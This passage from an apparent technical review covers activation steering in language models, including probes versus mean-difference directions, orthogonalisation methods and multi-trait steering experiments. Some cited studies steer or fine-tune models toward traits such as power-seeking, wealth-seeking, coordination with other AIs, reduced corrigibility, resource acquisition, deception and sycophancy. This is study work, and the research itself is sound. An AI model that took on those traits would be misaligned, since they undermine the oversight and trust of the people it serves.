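| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Truthfulness in Gemma is the exception. Matching the texts made the intermediate direction look much better there, but mainly because the mean difference's effect, the denominator of the ratio, fell by two-thirds, from 0.56 to 0.19. It fell because the matched prompt left out an instruction to answer only when certain. In all six cases, the steering optimum still lay closer to the mean difference than the probing optimum did.

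When they repeated the test at ten depths in each model, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations, although the two best ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference does not steer at all. The ordering also held when they rotated activations towards the direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the same side effect.

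The sweep also shows that detection accuracy is a poor guide to where steering works. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 28 of 32, but the mean difference's steering effect had fallen from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01. The small number of remaining layers cannot fully explain this drop, because sentiment steering was strongest at layer 28. These comparisons between layers are rough because each layer had its own side-effect budget.

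Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes behaviour. A direction's steering effect should then depend on its cosine with the mean difference and on how large a push the budget allows. At the probing end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The prediction was too low throughout in Gemma. It was also too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some other component must also steer sentiment in those two models.

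These results come from three models and two concepts, and the truthfulness directions were tested on the benchmark that produced them. The broad finding that detection works better at one end of the family and steering at the other seems solid, but the best λ for steering depends on the layer, the texts and the method of intervention.

### Evidence from other concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. The mean difference and a trained linear probe detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. As steering vectors, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence, fluency and relevance to the request.

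This matches Sadeghi and Becker's result on steering but not on detection, where the mean difference did far worse in their tests. The concepts probably explain part of the gap, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on the *AXBENCH* concepts, leaving little room for any method to stand out. Wu and colleagues also scored every token and kept the highest score, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token.

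Reading and steering do not always need different vectors. *AXBENCH* also trained one vector to do both, and it reached an AUROC of 0.938 for reading and a steering score of 0.543. A trained vector can lie off the path between the discriminant and the mean difference. All these vectors steered worse than prompting the model for the concept, which scored 0.894.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. In many cases the vector worked even though the answer could not yet be read from the activations with the model's own fixed output matrix. A small trained network did find the answer in five of ten cases, so some of these gaps come from the method used to read the activations.

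Pan and colleagues report the cosines closest to zero. They studied four values that arise in discussions of climate policy, such as factual accuracy and social justice. For each value, they trained a probe to detect whether a question involved it, and computed a contrast direction by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt that asked the model to emphasise the value. The average absolute cosine between a probe and its matching contrast direction was 0.025 to 0.037 across layers 8 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with an average of 0.012 for two random directions.

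The gap between the two numbers is not directly comparable to the 0.25 to 0.46 in Sadeghi and Becker's family, though it may look much larger, because Sadeghi and Becker applied two formulas to the same texts, while Pan and colleagues changed both the formula and the contrast. One direction separates questions that involve social justice from questions that do not, and the other separates a model told to stress social justice from the same model without that instruction. Those two directions would be unlikely to match closely whatever the formula.

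The steering results of Pan and colleagues do not support their conclusion that their probe directions have no causal effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, a judge model compared a steered response with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on the target value. It chose the steered response 55.5% of the time with the probe direction and 55.2% with the contrast direction, where 50% means no effect. Both effects are small, and the two directions seem to have steered about equally well even though they are almost unrelated.

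### Whether a larger gap means better steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that behaviours with a larger gap between their positive and negative activations were not easier to steer. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from capital letters and pirate speech to deception and impressions of Marie Curie. The correlation between the size of the gap and how strongly the trait appeared in the steered responses was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero.

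The paper is unclear about what it measured. It introduces separation as the difference between activations, but describes an analysis that uses the difference between trait scores on the two sets. The result is also an average over many kinds of behaviour. Steering worked well for personality traits but badly for public figures, which require knowledge as well as a manner of speaking, and any measure of distance is unlikely to capture that.

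Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger, and moved fewer test questions the wrong way, for behaviours whose pair differences agreed more closely, as measured by their cosines with one another. The length of the mean difference doesn't measure this agreement. If two pairs both differ by (3, 0), the mean difference is (3, 0). It is also (3, 0) if the pairs differ by (9, 0) and (−3, 0), even though the second pair points the other way. Only the first case gives reason to expect steering to work on a new example.

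The outcome measures differ too. Braun and colleagues measured the shift between two fixed answer options. This is close to the standard definition of steerability, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives as the slope of that shift against steering strength. Bas and Novak had a judge model score free text. A vector might reliably shift a choice between two letters without producing a convincing persona over a paragraph.

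### Many vectors, one behaviour

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a general reason why different vectors can have similar steering effects. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first entry of a two-entry activation. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −3) then has the same effect, although the last two have a cosine of −0.87. The model's behaviour therefore can't be used to single out one of the three as the correct direction.

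The general version uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in each activation entry. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output scores by about Jv. If some nonzero vector n has Jn = 0, then adding v + n also changes them by about Jv. The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. A steering vector is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the observations cannot single it out.

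The algebra is correct, but it relies on J having such ignored directions, and there are two difficulties. J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may matter on the next, and an equivalent vector has to be ignored on all of them. The paper also estimates the number of ignored directions by counting how many dimensions the activations vary in across 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, they can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of Llama's 4,096 would be counted as ignored however the model used them. Pushing along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect.

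For five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the experimenters steered with the mean difference v, then with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it. Classifiers scored the responses for the trait. The two sets of scores differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both negligible by the paper's threshold of 0.2.

However, the model's raw outputs did change, even though the trait stayed roughly the same. In a separate test, the random vector had the same length as v. Adding it to v changed Qwen's next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering with v had, and Llama's by 54% to 84% as much. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the proof does, namely that very different vectors can produce the same amount of formality or politeness while changing much else about the text.

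The paper also compared the mean difference with a principal component computed from the same pairs. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, the two vectors gave responses that scored almost alike. Both vectors may steer well in different ways, or neither may steer much at that strength. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the responses from each vector with those of the unsteered model.

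Braun and colleagues did make that comparison for their seven prompt formats, whose sometimes nearly orthogonal vectors all steered as intended on average.

### "The direction for truthfulness"

A formula and a fixed prompt set give exactly one vector, up to sign if the formula uses a principal component. Even if adding this vector makes the model more truthful, that doesn't show that the vector is how the model represents truthfulness, because other vectors would have passed the same test (non-identifiability).

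Even without that argument, the phrase "the direction for truthfulness" is ambiguous. It could refer to the vector that detects truth best or the one that moves the model most towards true answers, and in Sadeghi and Becker's models the cosine between these is below 0.5. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance gives the mean difference, up to scale, so one can reasonably regard them as a single concept with separate vectors for reading and writing. But that view still requires saying which vector one means.

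The layer matters just as much. Henry computed the mean difference at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 base models, then compared the directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers where a concept's separation rises and falls. Their average cosine was 0.285, far lower than sampling noise could explain. The same prompts and formula therefore give a direction for formality near the start of such a stretch that has little in common with the direction a few layers later.

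A claim about a direction is easier to check if it names the layer, formula, dataset and token position, as in "the layer-14 mean difference for truthfulness, from these TruthfulQA answers, read at the last token". This detail matters most in comparisons between models. If one team uses a logistic probe in Llama and another uses a mean difference in Qwen, the two directions may behave differently because of the formulas rather than the models. A rerun should therefore keep both the formula and the prompts the same, and should compare directions on the same task, either detection or steering.

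## How does orthogonalisation work, and what is it meant to remove?

A direction can contain more than its label suggests, even when the paper states the layer, formula and prompts. The doubt direction from the ferry texts was (2, 2, 1), with entries for doubt, length and formality. Researchers can subtract an unwanted component afterwards if they can't rewrite the prompts or if the same component appears in every direction.

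The result of the subtraction depends on how accurately the researcher has estimated the unwanted component. If the length direction is exactly (0, 1, 0), subtracting the component along it from (2, 2, 1) leaves (2, 0, 1), which still contains all of the doubt. But if the longer texts used to find the length direction also contained more hedging, the estimated direction might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the component along that direction leaves (0.32, −0.24, 1), which removes most of the doubt as well as most of the length and leaves mainly formality.

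### Subtracting one direction from another

Let u be a unit vector. The projection of v on u is (u · v)u, the part of v that lies along u. Orthogonalising v against u means subtracting that part:

v′ = v − (u · v)u

The dot product of u and v′ is then u · v − (u · v)(u · u), which is zero because u has length 1.

The unit vectors v = (1, 0) and u = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The projection of v onto u is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48), and subtracting it from v leaves (0.36, −0.48). This remainder has length 0.6, and its cosine with v is also 0.6. In general, if two unit vectors have cosine c, the remainder's length and its cosine with the original vector are both √(1 − c²).

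The result depends on which direction is kept fixed. Orthogonalising (1, 0) against (0.8, 0.6) and rescaling gives the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). Orthogonalising (0.8, 0.6) against (1, 0) and rescaling gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). In each case, one concept keeps its original direction and the other loses its component along that direction.

Researchers usually rescale the remainder to unit length, which also magnifies any estimation error. At a cosine of 0.98, only a fifth of the length remains, so rescaling multiplies the error by five. The table assumes that each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the one unlimited data would give, and that the errors are independent of each other and of both concepts. The last column compares the rescaled remainder with the one perfect estimates would produce.

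| Cosine between v and u | Length left after removal | Cosine of the remainder with the true remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In the last row, half of the remainder's squared length is error. The assumed cosine of 0.99 is roughly what Henry's 250 pairs per concept imply for most models, where directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of about 0.97. For Gemma-2-2b, where that cosine was only 0.76, the same calculation gives a last entry of about 0.35.

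Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided this problem by leaving out pairs of directions that overlapped too much. They were testing whether a model responds more to a push along one concept's direction than to a push along a mixture of two, and their method needed the two directions to be orthogonal. They extracted 33 directions from matched prompts, covering 14 contrasts such as tense and sentiment, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Of the 528 pairs, they kept the 318 whose cosine was below 0.1 in absolute value. Even at a cosine of 0.1, the orthogonalised vector has a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so its label still fits.

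Pairs of natural languages were rejected especially often, and the prompt design probably explains part of their overlap. Each language direction was computed by subtracting activations on the same English sentences. Suppose the French, German and English activations f, g and e were orthogonal and of length 1. Then f − e and g − e would each have length √2 and their dot product would be e · e = 1, so their cosine would be 0.5 purely because of the shared English term. The filter keeps the labels accurate, but it limits the conclusions to concepts that already barely overlapped.

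### More than two directions

The Gram–Schmidt process extends the subtraction to a list. It keeps the first direction, orthogonalises the second against it, and then orthogonalises the third against both results:

e₁ = u₁
e₂ ∝ u₂ − (e₁ · u₂)e₁
e₃ ∝ u₃ − (e₁ · u₃)e₁ − (e₂ · u₃)e₂

The symbol ∝ means that each vector is rescaled to length 1. The third line must use the cleaned e₂ rather than the raw u₂, because subtracting the projections on both u₁ and u₂ would remove their shared component twice. Suppose u₁ = (1, 0, 0), u₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and u₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting the projections of u₃ on u₁ and u₂ gives (−0.38, −0.29, 0.8), which is orthogonal to neither. The cleaned e₂ is (0, 1, 0), which gives the correct remainder, (0, 0, 0.8).

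Often only one direction matters and the rest are nuisances. The researcher can then remove their whole span, meaning every vector that some weighted sum of them can produce:

v′ = v − QQᵀv

The columns of Q are orthonormal vectors (orthogonal and of length 1) that span the nuisances and can be computed with Gram–Schmidt. The order of the nuisances no longer matters, because any order gives the same span. Each added nuisance shortens what remains of v or leaves it unchanged. If v is close to a weighted sum of the nuisances, as the direction for one of twenty related personality traits might be, almost nothing will be left.

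Some methods do the opposite and keep only the part of a direction that lies inside a span. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each of the Big Five personality traits, found the main axes along which the five directions vary, and replaced each direction v with QQᵀv, its projection onto those axes. The axes are orthogonal to one another, but the projected trait vectors need not be, although the paper's overview describes them as orthogonal.

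Symmetric orthogonalisation, which the chemist Per-Olov Löwdin introduced, treats all the directions alike. If S is the matrix whose columns are the directions and G = SᵀS is the table of their dot products, the new set is

E = SG^(−1/2)

Symmetric orthogonalisation turns two unit vectors outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37° apart, so each turns by about 26.6°, giving (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Each new vector has a cosine of about 0.89 with its original, whereas one-sided subtraction leaves one vector unchanged and gives the other a cosine of 0.6 with its original. The symmetric result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training a model on a reward and several constraints at once, uses symmetric orthogonalisation for that reason.

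One-sided subtraction suits removing a nuisance from a concept, while the symmetric version suits two concepts that matter equally. The symmetric version still has the noise problem, because half of each new vector's squared length comes from the rescaled difference between the two originals. At a cosine of 0.98, that difference has a length of only 0.2 before rescaling.

### Editing a direction or editing the activations

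All these formulas change a direction once, before anyone uses it. Researchers also apply the same subtraction to the activations themselves, at every token as the model runs:

a′ = a − (u · a)u

Orthogonalising against u deletes whatever the model had stored along u. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) removes whole concepts this way, by splitting the activation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement, then projecting activations onto the complement.

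A probe's score is the same whether the researcher removes u from the direction or from the activation, so the score can't be used to tell which was done. For example, with u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 0) as before, and an activation of (5, 5), removing u from v gives the edited direction (0.36, −0.48) and a score of 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. Removing u from the activation instead gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8), and the score along the original direction v is also −0.6.

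When steering, orthogonalising the vector against u has a different effect from deleting u from the activations. Adding five times the orthogonalised vector (0.36, −0.48) to the activation (5, 5) gives (6.8, 2.6), whose dot product with u is still 7, so steering leaves the activation's component along u unchanged. Deleting u sets that component to 0 for every text, including texts in which the concept was strongly present. An experiment that deletes a sycophancy direction from the activations therefore tests something different from one that steers with a warmth vector orthogonalised against sycophancy, although a paper might describe both as "removing sycophancy".

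Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector's length changes the effect of adding it but not of deleting its direction, because the deletion formula uses only the unit vector. If both interventions work, that is evidence for two separate claims, though papers often report it as evidence for one.

### A shared axis of fine-tuning drift

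One reason to orthogonalise is that all the directions in a collection may share a component. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, such as humility or resource acquisition. They ran 50 neutral prompts through the base model and each copy, and took the average shift in layer 31 activations from the base model to the copy as that trait's direction. Any effect that fine-tuning had on all the copies is therefore part of every direction.

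All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, including pairs for traits that behave as opposites. A single shared axis accounted for 52% of the directions' norm. If each unit direction were 0.52 times this axis plus an unrelated remainder, the shared axis alone would give any two a cosine of 0.52², or 0.27.

Hunter and colleagues projected the axis out and checked whether opposite traits now pointed in opposite directions. They were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Random pairs are the right comparison because projecting out the mean of a set of vectors always creates some negative cosines, which a researcher expecting opposites could easily misread. The remaining vectors must add up to zero, so with 24 of similar length, the average cosine is about −1/23.

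It is not clear what the axis represents. Hunter and colleagues measured behaviour in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model with chat training, and found that the average side effect of fine-tuning on any trait resembled a return to its base model (correlation 0.88 across traits). That can't explain the axis, because the 24 copies started from a base model. The axis might reflect the style of whichever model wrote the training texts. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B shifted towards Qwen3-8B's traits (correlation 0.90). But when a Nemotron model wrote the answers, the correlation was only 0.38, no better than chance.

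The mean of 24 trait directions also contains anything most of the traits share, so projecting it out removes that too. Copies trained on examples of no particular trait would give a safer estimate of the drift that fine-tuning causes anyway. Hunter and colleagues trained such copies for their behavioural tests, but the shifts in those copies correlated at only 0.46 with the average side effect of trait training, so the two estimates are not interchangeable.

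### The yes/no component in paired questions

An unwanted component can also come from the format of the prompts. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, studied sets of about 700 yes/no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. Each pair is one question followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. For some questions "Yes" is the answer that shows the trait, and for the rest it is "No". The difference between the two activations is therefore

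d = ±t + b

where b is the contribution of the trait and t is the contribution of the answer word, the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation. The sign records only which answer the question's author had matched to the trait. At every one of 32 layers, the differences formed the same two groups of 350.

If "Yes" shows the trait in half the questions and "No" shows it in the other half, the yes/no components +t and −t cancel in the mean difference, and there is nothing to remove. If "Yes" shows the trait in 60% of the questions, the mean difference contains 0.6t − 0.4t = 0.2t, which could be large relative to the trait component b if t is much longer than b. Even with balanced questions, the first principal component of the uncentred differences would be the yes/no axis if t is longer than b and orthogonal to it.

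To estimate t, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the differences for the "Yes" questions and for the "No" questions, then took half the gap between the two averages. They projected this estimate out only as a diagnostic and never steered with the projected vectors. They also worked out when the projection helps a direction separate the two classes. If ε is the cosine between the direction and the unwanted axis, the projection multiplies the squared gap between the classes by 1 − ε². Separation therefore improves only if the variance within each class falls by a larger fraction than ε². With ε = 0.3, the variance has to fall by more than 9%.

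This rule applies to any nuisance, at least for detection. Subtracting a component that barely varies within the classes makes a probe worse, even if the component is unrelated to the concept, because it narrows the gap between the classes and removes little noise.

### Setting two traits separately

Sometimes both directions are of interest, rather than one being a nuisance. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model used for therapy, which should be warm but not sycophantic. Steering a model away from sycophancy reduced its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%, because the two vectors overlap. The paper's vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs had a correlation of 0.87. At a cosine of 0.87, one-sided subtraction would leave whichever vector came second with about half its length.

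The method Ogasawara and colleagues call orthogonalisation describes each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains, without changing the vectors themselves. With u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), for example, the activation (5, 5) is −1.67u₁ + 8.33u₂, so its new coordinates are −1.67 and 8.33. The user sets each coordinate to a target value. In activations with thousands of entries, the part outside the span of the vectors stays the same.

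The new coordinates are independent by construction. Raising the first by 1 adds u₁ to the activation and leaves the second at 8.33. But adding u₁ still raises the ordinary dot product with u₂ by 0.8, so a probe along u₂ would register the change. Adding a fixed amount to the first coordinate is the same as ordinary steering with u₁, so any advantage must come from setting coordinates to target values instead of adding to them, or from how the method scales each step.

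The first coordinate is the dot product of the activation with (1, −1.33), which is the remainder (0.36, −0.48) divided by 0.36. So the method measures this coordinate with the orthogonalised direction and steers with the original one.

Making two vectors orthogonal does not guarantee that steering with one will leave the behaviour linked to the other unchanged, and slightly overlapping vectors may be good enough. The personality vectors in *PERSONA* were only approximately orthogonal, and steering towards nervousness raised carelessness just 18% as much as it raised nervousness.

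### How orthogonal are unrelated directions?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension. A cosine of 0.02 between two extracted directions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two concepts separately, since random directions often have cosines that small.

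Removing a random direction from v is a weak control for removing u. In 4,096 dimensions, it deletes on average 1/4,096 of v's squared length, so it will almost never change anything. A fairer control would remove a random direction that has the same cosine with v as u does.

Directions built from real activations overlap more than this calculation suggests, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 40 directions by averaging differences between randomly paired texts, which share no concept. Of the 780 pairs of directions, 70 had a cosine of at least 0.1 in absolute value. For truly random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, 0.1 is about six standard deviations from zero, so essentially no pairs should reach it. An overlap of 0.1 between two concept directions may therefore arise only because both came from the same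 model.

### Orthogonal under which inner product?

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it defines lengths and angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but nothing in a model's training requires it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of the computation, where the model scores each word in its vocabulary by the dot product of that word's vector with the final activation. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves every score the same.

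Suppose two word directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, and the final activation is (1, 1). The scores are 2 and 0. Doubling the first entry of each word direction and halving the first entry of the activation gives (2, 1), (2, −1) and (0.5, 1). The scores are still 2 and 0, but the cosine between the two word directions is now 0.6. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which angle is right.

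Park and colleagues choose an inner product by considering which concepts ought to be orthogonal. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that makes every such pair orthogonal. They assume that a randomly chosen word's value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one, and propose the formula

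⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Other causal inner products would fit their assumptions too, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them. An equivalent method is to multiply every vector by C^(−1/2), which is called whitening, and then use the ordinary dot product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this form to test whether language concepts are separable in a model.

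The choice of inner product can greatly change the result of orthogonalisation. Suppose the word vectors have variance 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation. Under this inner product, the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.32, compared with 0.8 under the dot product. Orthogonalising the first vector against the second gives (0.90, −0.08), which is close to the original, whereas the dot product gives (0.36, −0.48).

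Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, using pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. The ordinary dot product gave broadly similar results in LLaMA-2, although it showed large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked. Comparing model families with ordinary cosines could therefore show differences that come from the geometry of the word vectors rather than from the concepts.

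The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. It repeats an analysis from a paper on categories of concepts. After whitening, words for joy were close to orthogonal to the direction for sadness, though one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories of random objects, such as "toaster" and "penguin", gave the same pattern, and so did random, untrained word vectors. If the activations had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant.

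The objection is a strong argument against treating orthogonality after whitening as a discovery about the model. It is weaker against the overlaps that remain after whitening, such as those between verb forms, because whitening alone probably would not produce them. Both sides consider only concepts that a pair of single words can express, and only the model's last step. Neither offers an inner product for sycophancy or truthfulness in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

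Yao and colleagues point out that rotating a space or rescaling it evenly preserves orthogonality, but applying an arbitrary invertible matrix generally does not. Directions that are orthogonal in one model may therefore not stay orthogonal when a fitted map carries them to another. They also note that steering vectors and probes change differently under such a matrix, so the cosine between the two always depends on a choice of inner product.

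This affects orthogonalisation even within a single model, because one must choose which of a concept's vectors to orthogonalise against. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the mean difference was (1, 1) and the best probe was (0.06, 1.00). The direction (0.71, −0.71) is exactly orthogonal to the mean difference, but its cosine with the probe is −0.66, so adding it would substantially lower the probe's score for the concept. Orthogonalising against the probe instead would prevent this, and is equivalent to requiring orthogonality to the mean difference under the inner product xᵀΣ⁻¹y, where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. But the resulting steering vector could still have a component along the mean difference, which usually steers the concept best.

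## Does orthogonalising two directions make their effects independent?

Orthogonalising two vectors guarantees only that their dot product is zero at the layer where the researcher does the subtraction. Researchers usually want an effect on behaviour, such as making a model warmer without making it more sycophantic. To expect that from orthogonal vectors, they must assume that everything the model computes after that layer keeps the two effects separate. Several groups have tested this assumption by steering with orthogonalised vectors and measuring both behaviours. Subtracting an unwanted surface feature has worked fairly well, but making two meaningful traits independent mostly has not.

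### Why a right angle may not be enough

Suppose an activation has two entries, the warmth vector is (1, 0) and the sycophancy vector is (0, 1). If the later layers compute a sycophancy score as 0.5 times the first entry plus the second, adding the warmth vector raises that score half as much as adding the sycophancy vector does, even though the two vectors are orthogonal. A small push changes a score by the push's dot product with the score's gradient, which is one row of the Jacobian described earlier and here equals (0.5, 1). A vector extracted from prompts may not point along the gradient, so a push orthogonal to that vector can still change the score.

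The later layers are also nonlinear, so the gradient changes with the activation. If the score were the product of the two entries, adding (1, 0) to the activation (2, 0) would not change the score, but adding it to (2, 3) would raise the score by 3. Two vectors could therefore look independent when tested one at a time but interfere when applied together.

The third difficulty is that a model's output becomes part of its input as it generates text. Once steering has produced a few warm sentences, they influence the next ones much as a warm prompt would. If warmth and flattery occurred together in the training data, the warm sentences may lead to flattery regardless of the angle between the two vectors.

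### Removing a word from a style vector

The clearest success so far came from orthogonalising against a nuisance rather than a second behaviour. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, extracted a direction for explaining by analogy, using prompts that asked for either a technical explanation or an analogy. At a multiplier of 1, the raw mean difference made the chat-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT compare a network handshake to knocking on a door. At a multiplier of 2, the model mostly repeated the word "imagine".

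Xu traced the loop to the vector the model uses to score "Imagine" as the next word. This word vector accounted for about 10% of the steering vector's norm in Gemma and 8% in Llama. Projecting out the problematic word directions shortened the steering vector by only 1–5%. At a multiplier of 2, this reduced the count of "Imagine" in Gemma's output from 37–40 to 3–6. In Llama, which had barely been looping, the count fell from 4 to 1.

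Orthogonalisation probably worked here because the residual stream carries the unwanted "Imagine" component directly to the final word scores. The nonlinear layers in between can change the component's effect but aren't needed to produce it, so subtracting the component lowers the score for "Imagine" almost directly.

The benefit was also narrow, because removing the word stopped it from repeating but did not let Gemma tolerate strong steering. At multipliers of 0.5 to 1, where steering worked best, the raw and orthogonalised vectors performed alike. At 3 and above, the orthogonalised vector could make the model loop on other words, such as "Okay" and "picture". On the 300 test prompts, where Xu used only the orthogonalised vector, the Gemma models still did best at 1 and collapsed from 1.5 upwards.

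### Setting two traits at once

Ogasawara and colleagues tested independence more directly, with five traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat: seeking power, seeking wealth, coordinating with other AIs, accepting correction (corrigibility) and preferring immediate rewards (myopia).

When vectors overlap, setting target values for one trait after another gives a result that depends on the order, unlike adding fixed vectors. Each step can move the traits set earlier off their targets. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation is (5, 5), and the target dot products are 2 with the first vector and 0 with the second. Setting the first moves the activation to (2, 5). Setting the second then moves it to (−1.68, 2.24), so its dot product with the first vector is −1.68 instead of 2. In the opposite order, the final dot product is 2 with the first vector, but 2.08 instead of 0 with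 the second. The orthogonalised coordinates described earlier remove this dependence on order, both in theory and in the experiments.

To measure interference, they gave the model two-option questions and scored how strongly it favoured the answer that showed a trait. They then varied the strength of a second trait from −2 to 2 and took the standard deviation of the first trait's score, which would be zero if the two were completely independent. Across ten pairings with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, the standard deviation averaged 1.51 for ordinary adding and 0.83 for orthogonalised setting.

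Most of this improvement came from setting and not from orthogonalising. Plain setting averaged 0.98 when the measured trait went first and 0.36 when it went last. The mean of those two figures is 0.67, which is better than the orthogonalised result. The wealth-seeking scores show the same thing on a single scale, with four different second traits:

| Second trait | Cosine with wealth-seeking | Adding | Plain setting, wealth first | Orthogonalised setting |
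|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Myopia | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Setting helped even with myopia, whose vector was already nearly orthogonal. The last column also rises with the original cosine, although the transformation separates all four pairs equally well. Something that made the vectors overlap still links the behaviours after the transformation. Orthogonalising did help some other pairs. For example, it reduced power-seeking's sensitivity to coordination from 1.49 under plain setting with power first to 1.11.

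The case for orthogonalising is stronger in free text. When a judge model scored written answers from 0 to 10, orthogonalised setting moved the traits on average 15–18% further than adding, while plain setting hardly moved them at all. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, orthogonalised setting did worse than plain setting by 5.5 percentage points on a truthfulness benchmark, 1 point on a toxicity benchmark and 2.5 points on a bias benchmark.

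The repeat on Qwen3-8B gave mixed results. It measured how far one trait's score could move while a second trait was held low or high. With the second trait low, the movement averaged 0.69 for orthogonalised setting and 0.54 for adding. With it high, adding moved the score further, by 0.62 to 0.38. Orthogonalised setting's lead in the low case depends on a single pairing, power-seeking with coordination held low. Without that pairing, adding moves the score further in the low case too, by 0.59 to 0.44.

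Orthogonalising only partly separated warmth and sycophancy, the pair that motivated the method. Steering towards warmth and away from sycophancy by ordinary addition reduced the warmth score from 61.5% to 30%. With the orthogonalised methods the warmth score was 42–43%, and the sycophancy score was 51.5%, the same as with ordinary addition. One of these methods still added a fixed amount to each coordinate, which is equivalent to ordinary steering, so its higher warmth score must come from the size of the amounts it added.

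Ogasawara and colleagues tried to avoid this overlap when they wrote the prompts. Each set of answers varied in tone from very cold to very warm, while the content and degree of agreement stayed fixed. But answer length still predicted tone, so the warmth vector may partly encode length. The researchers suspect that some examples show both traits regardless of their intended label.

### Five personality traits, before and after

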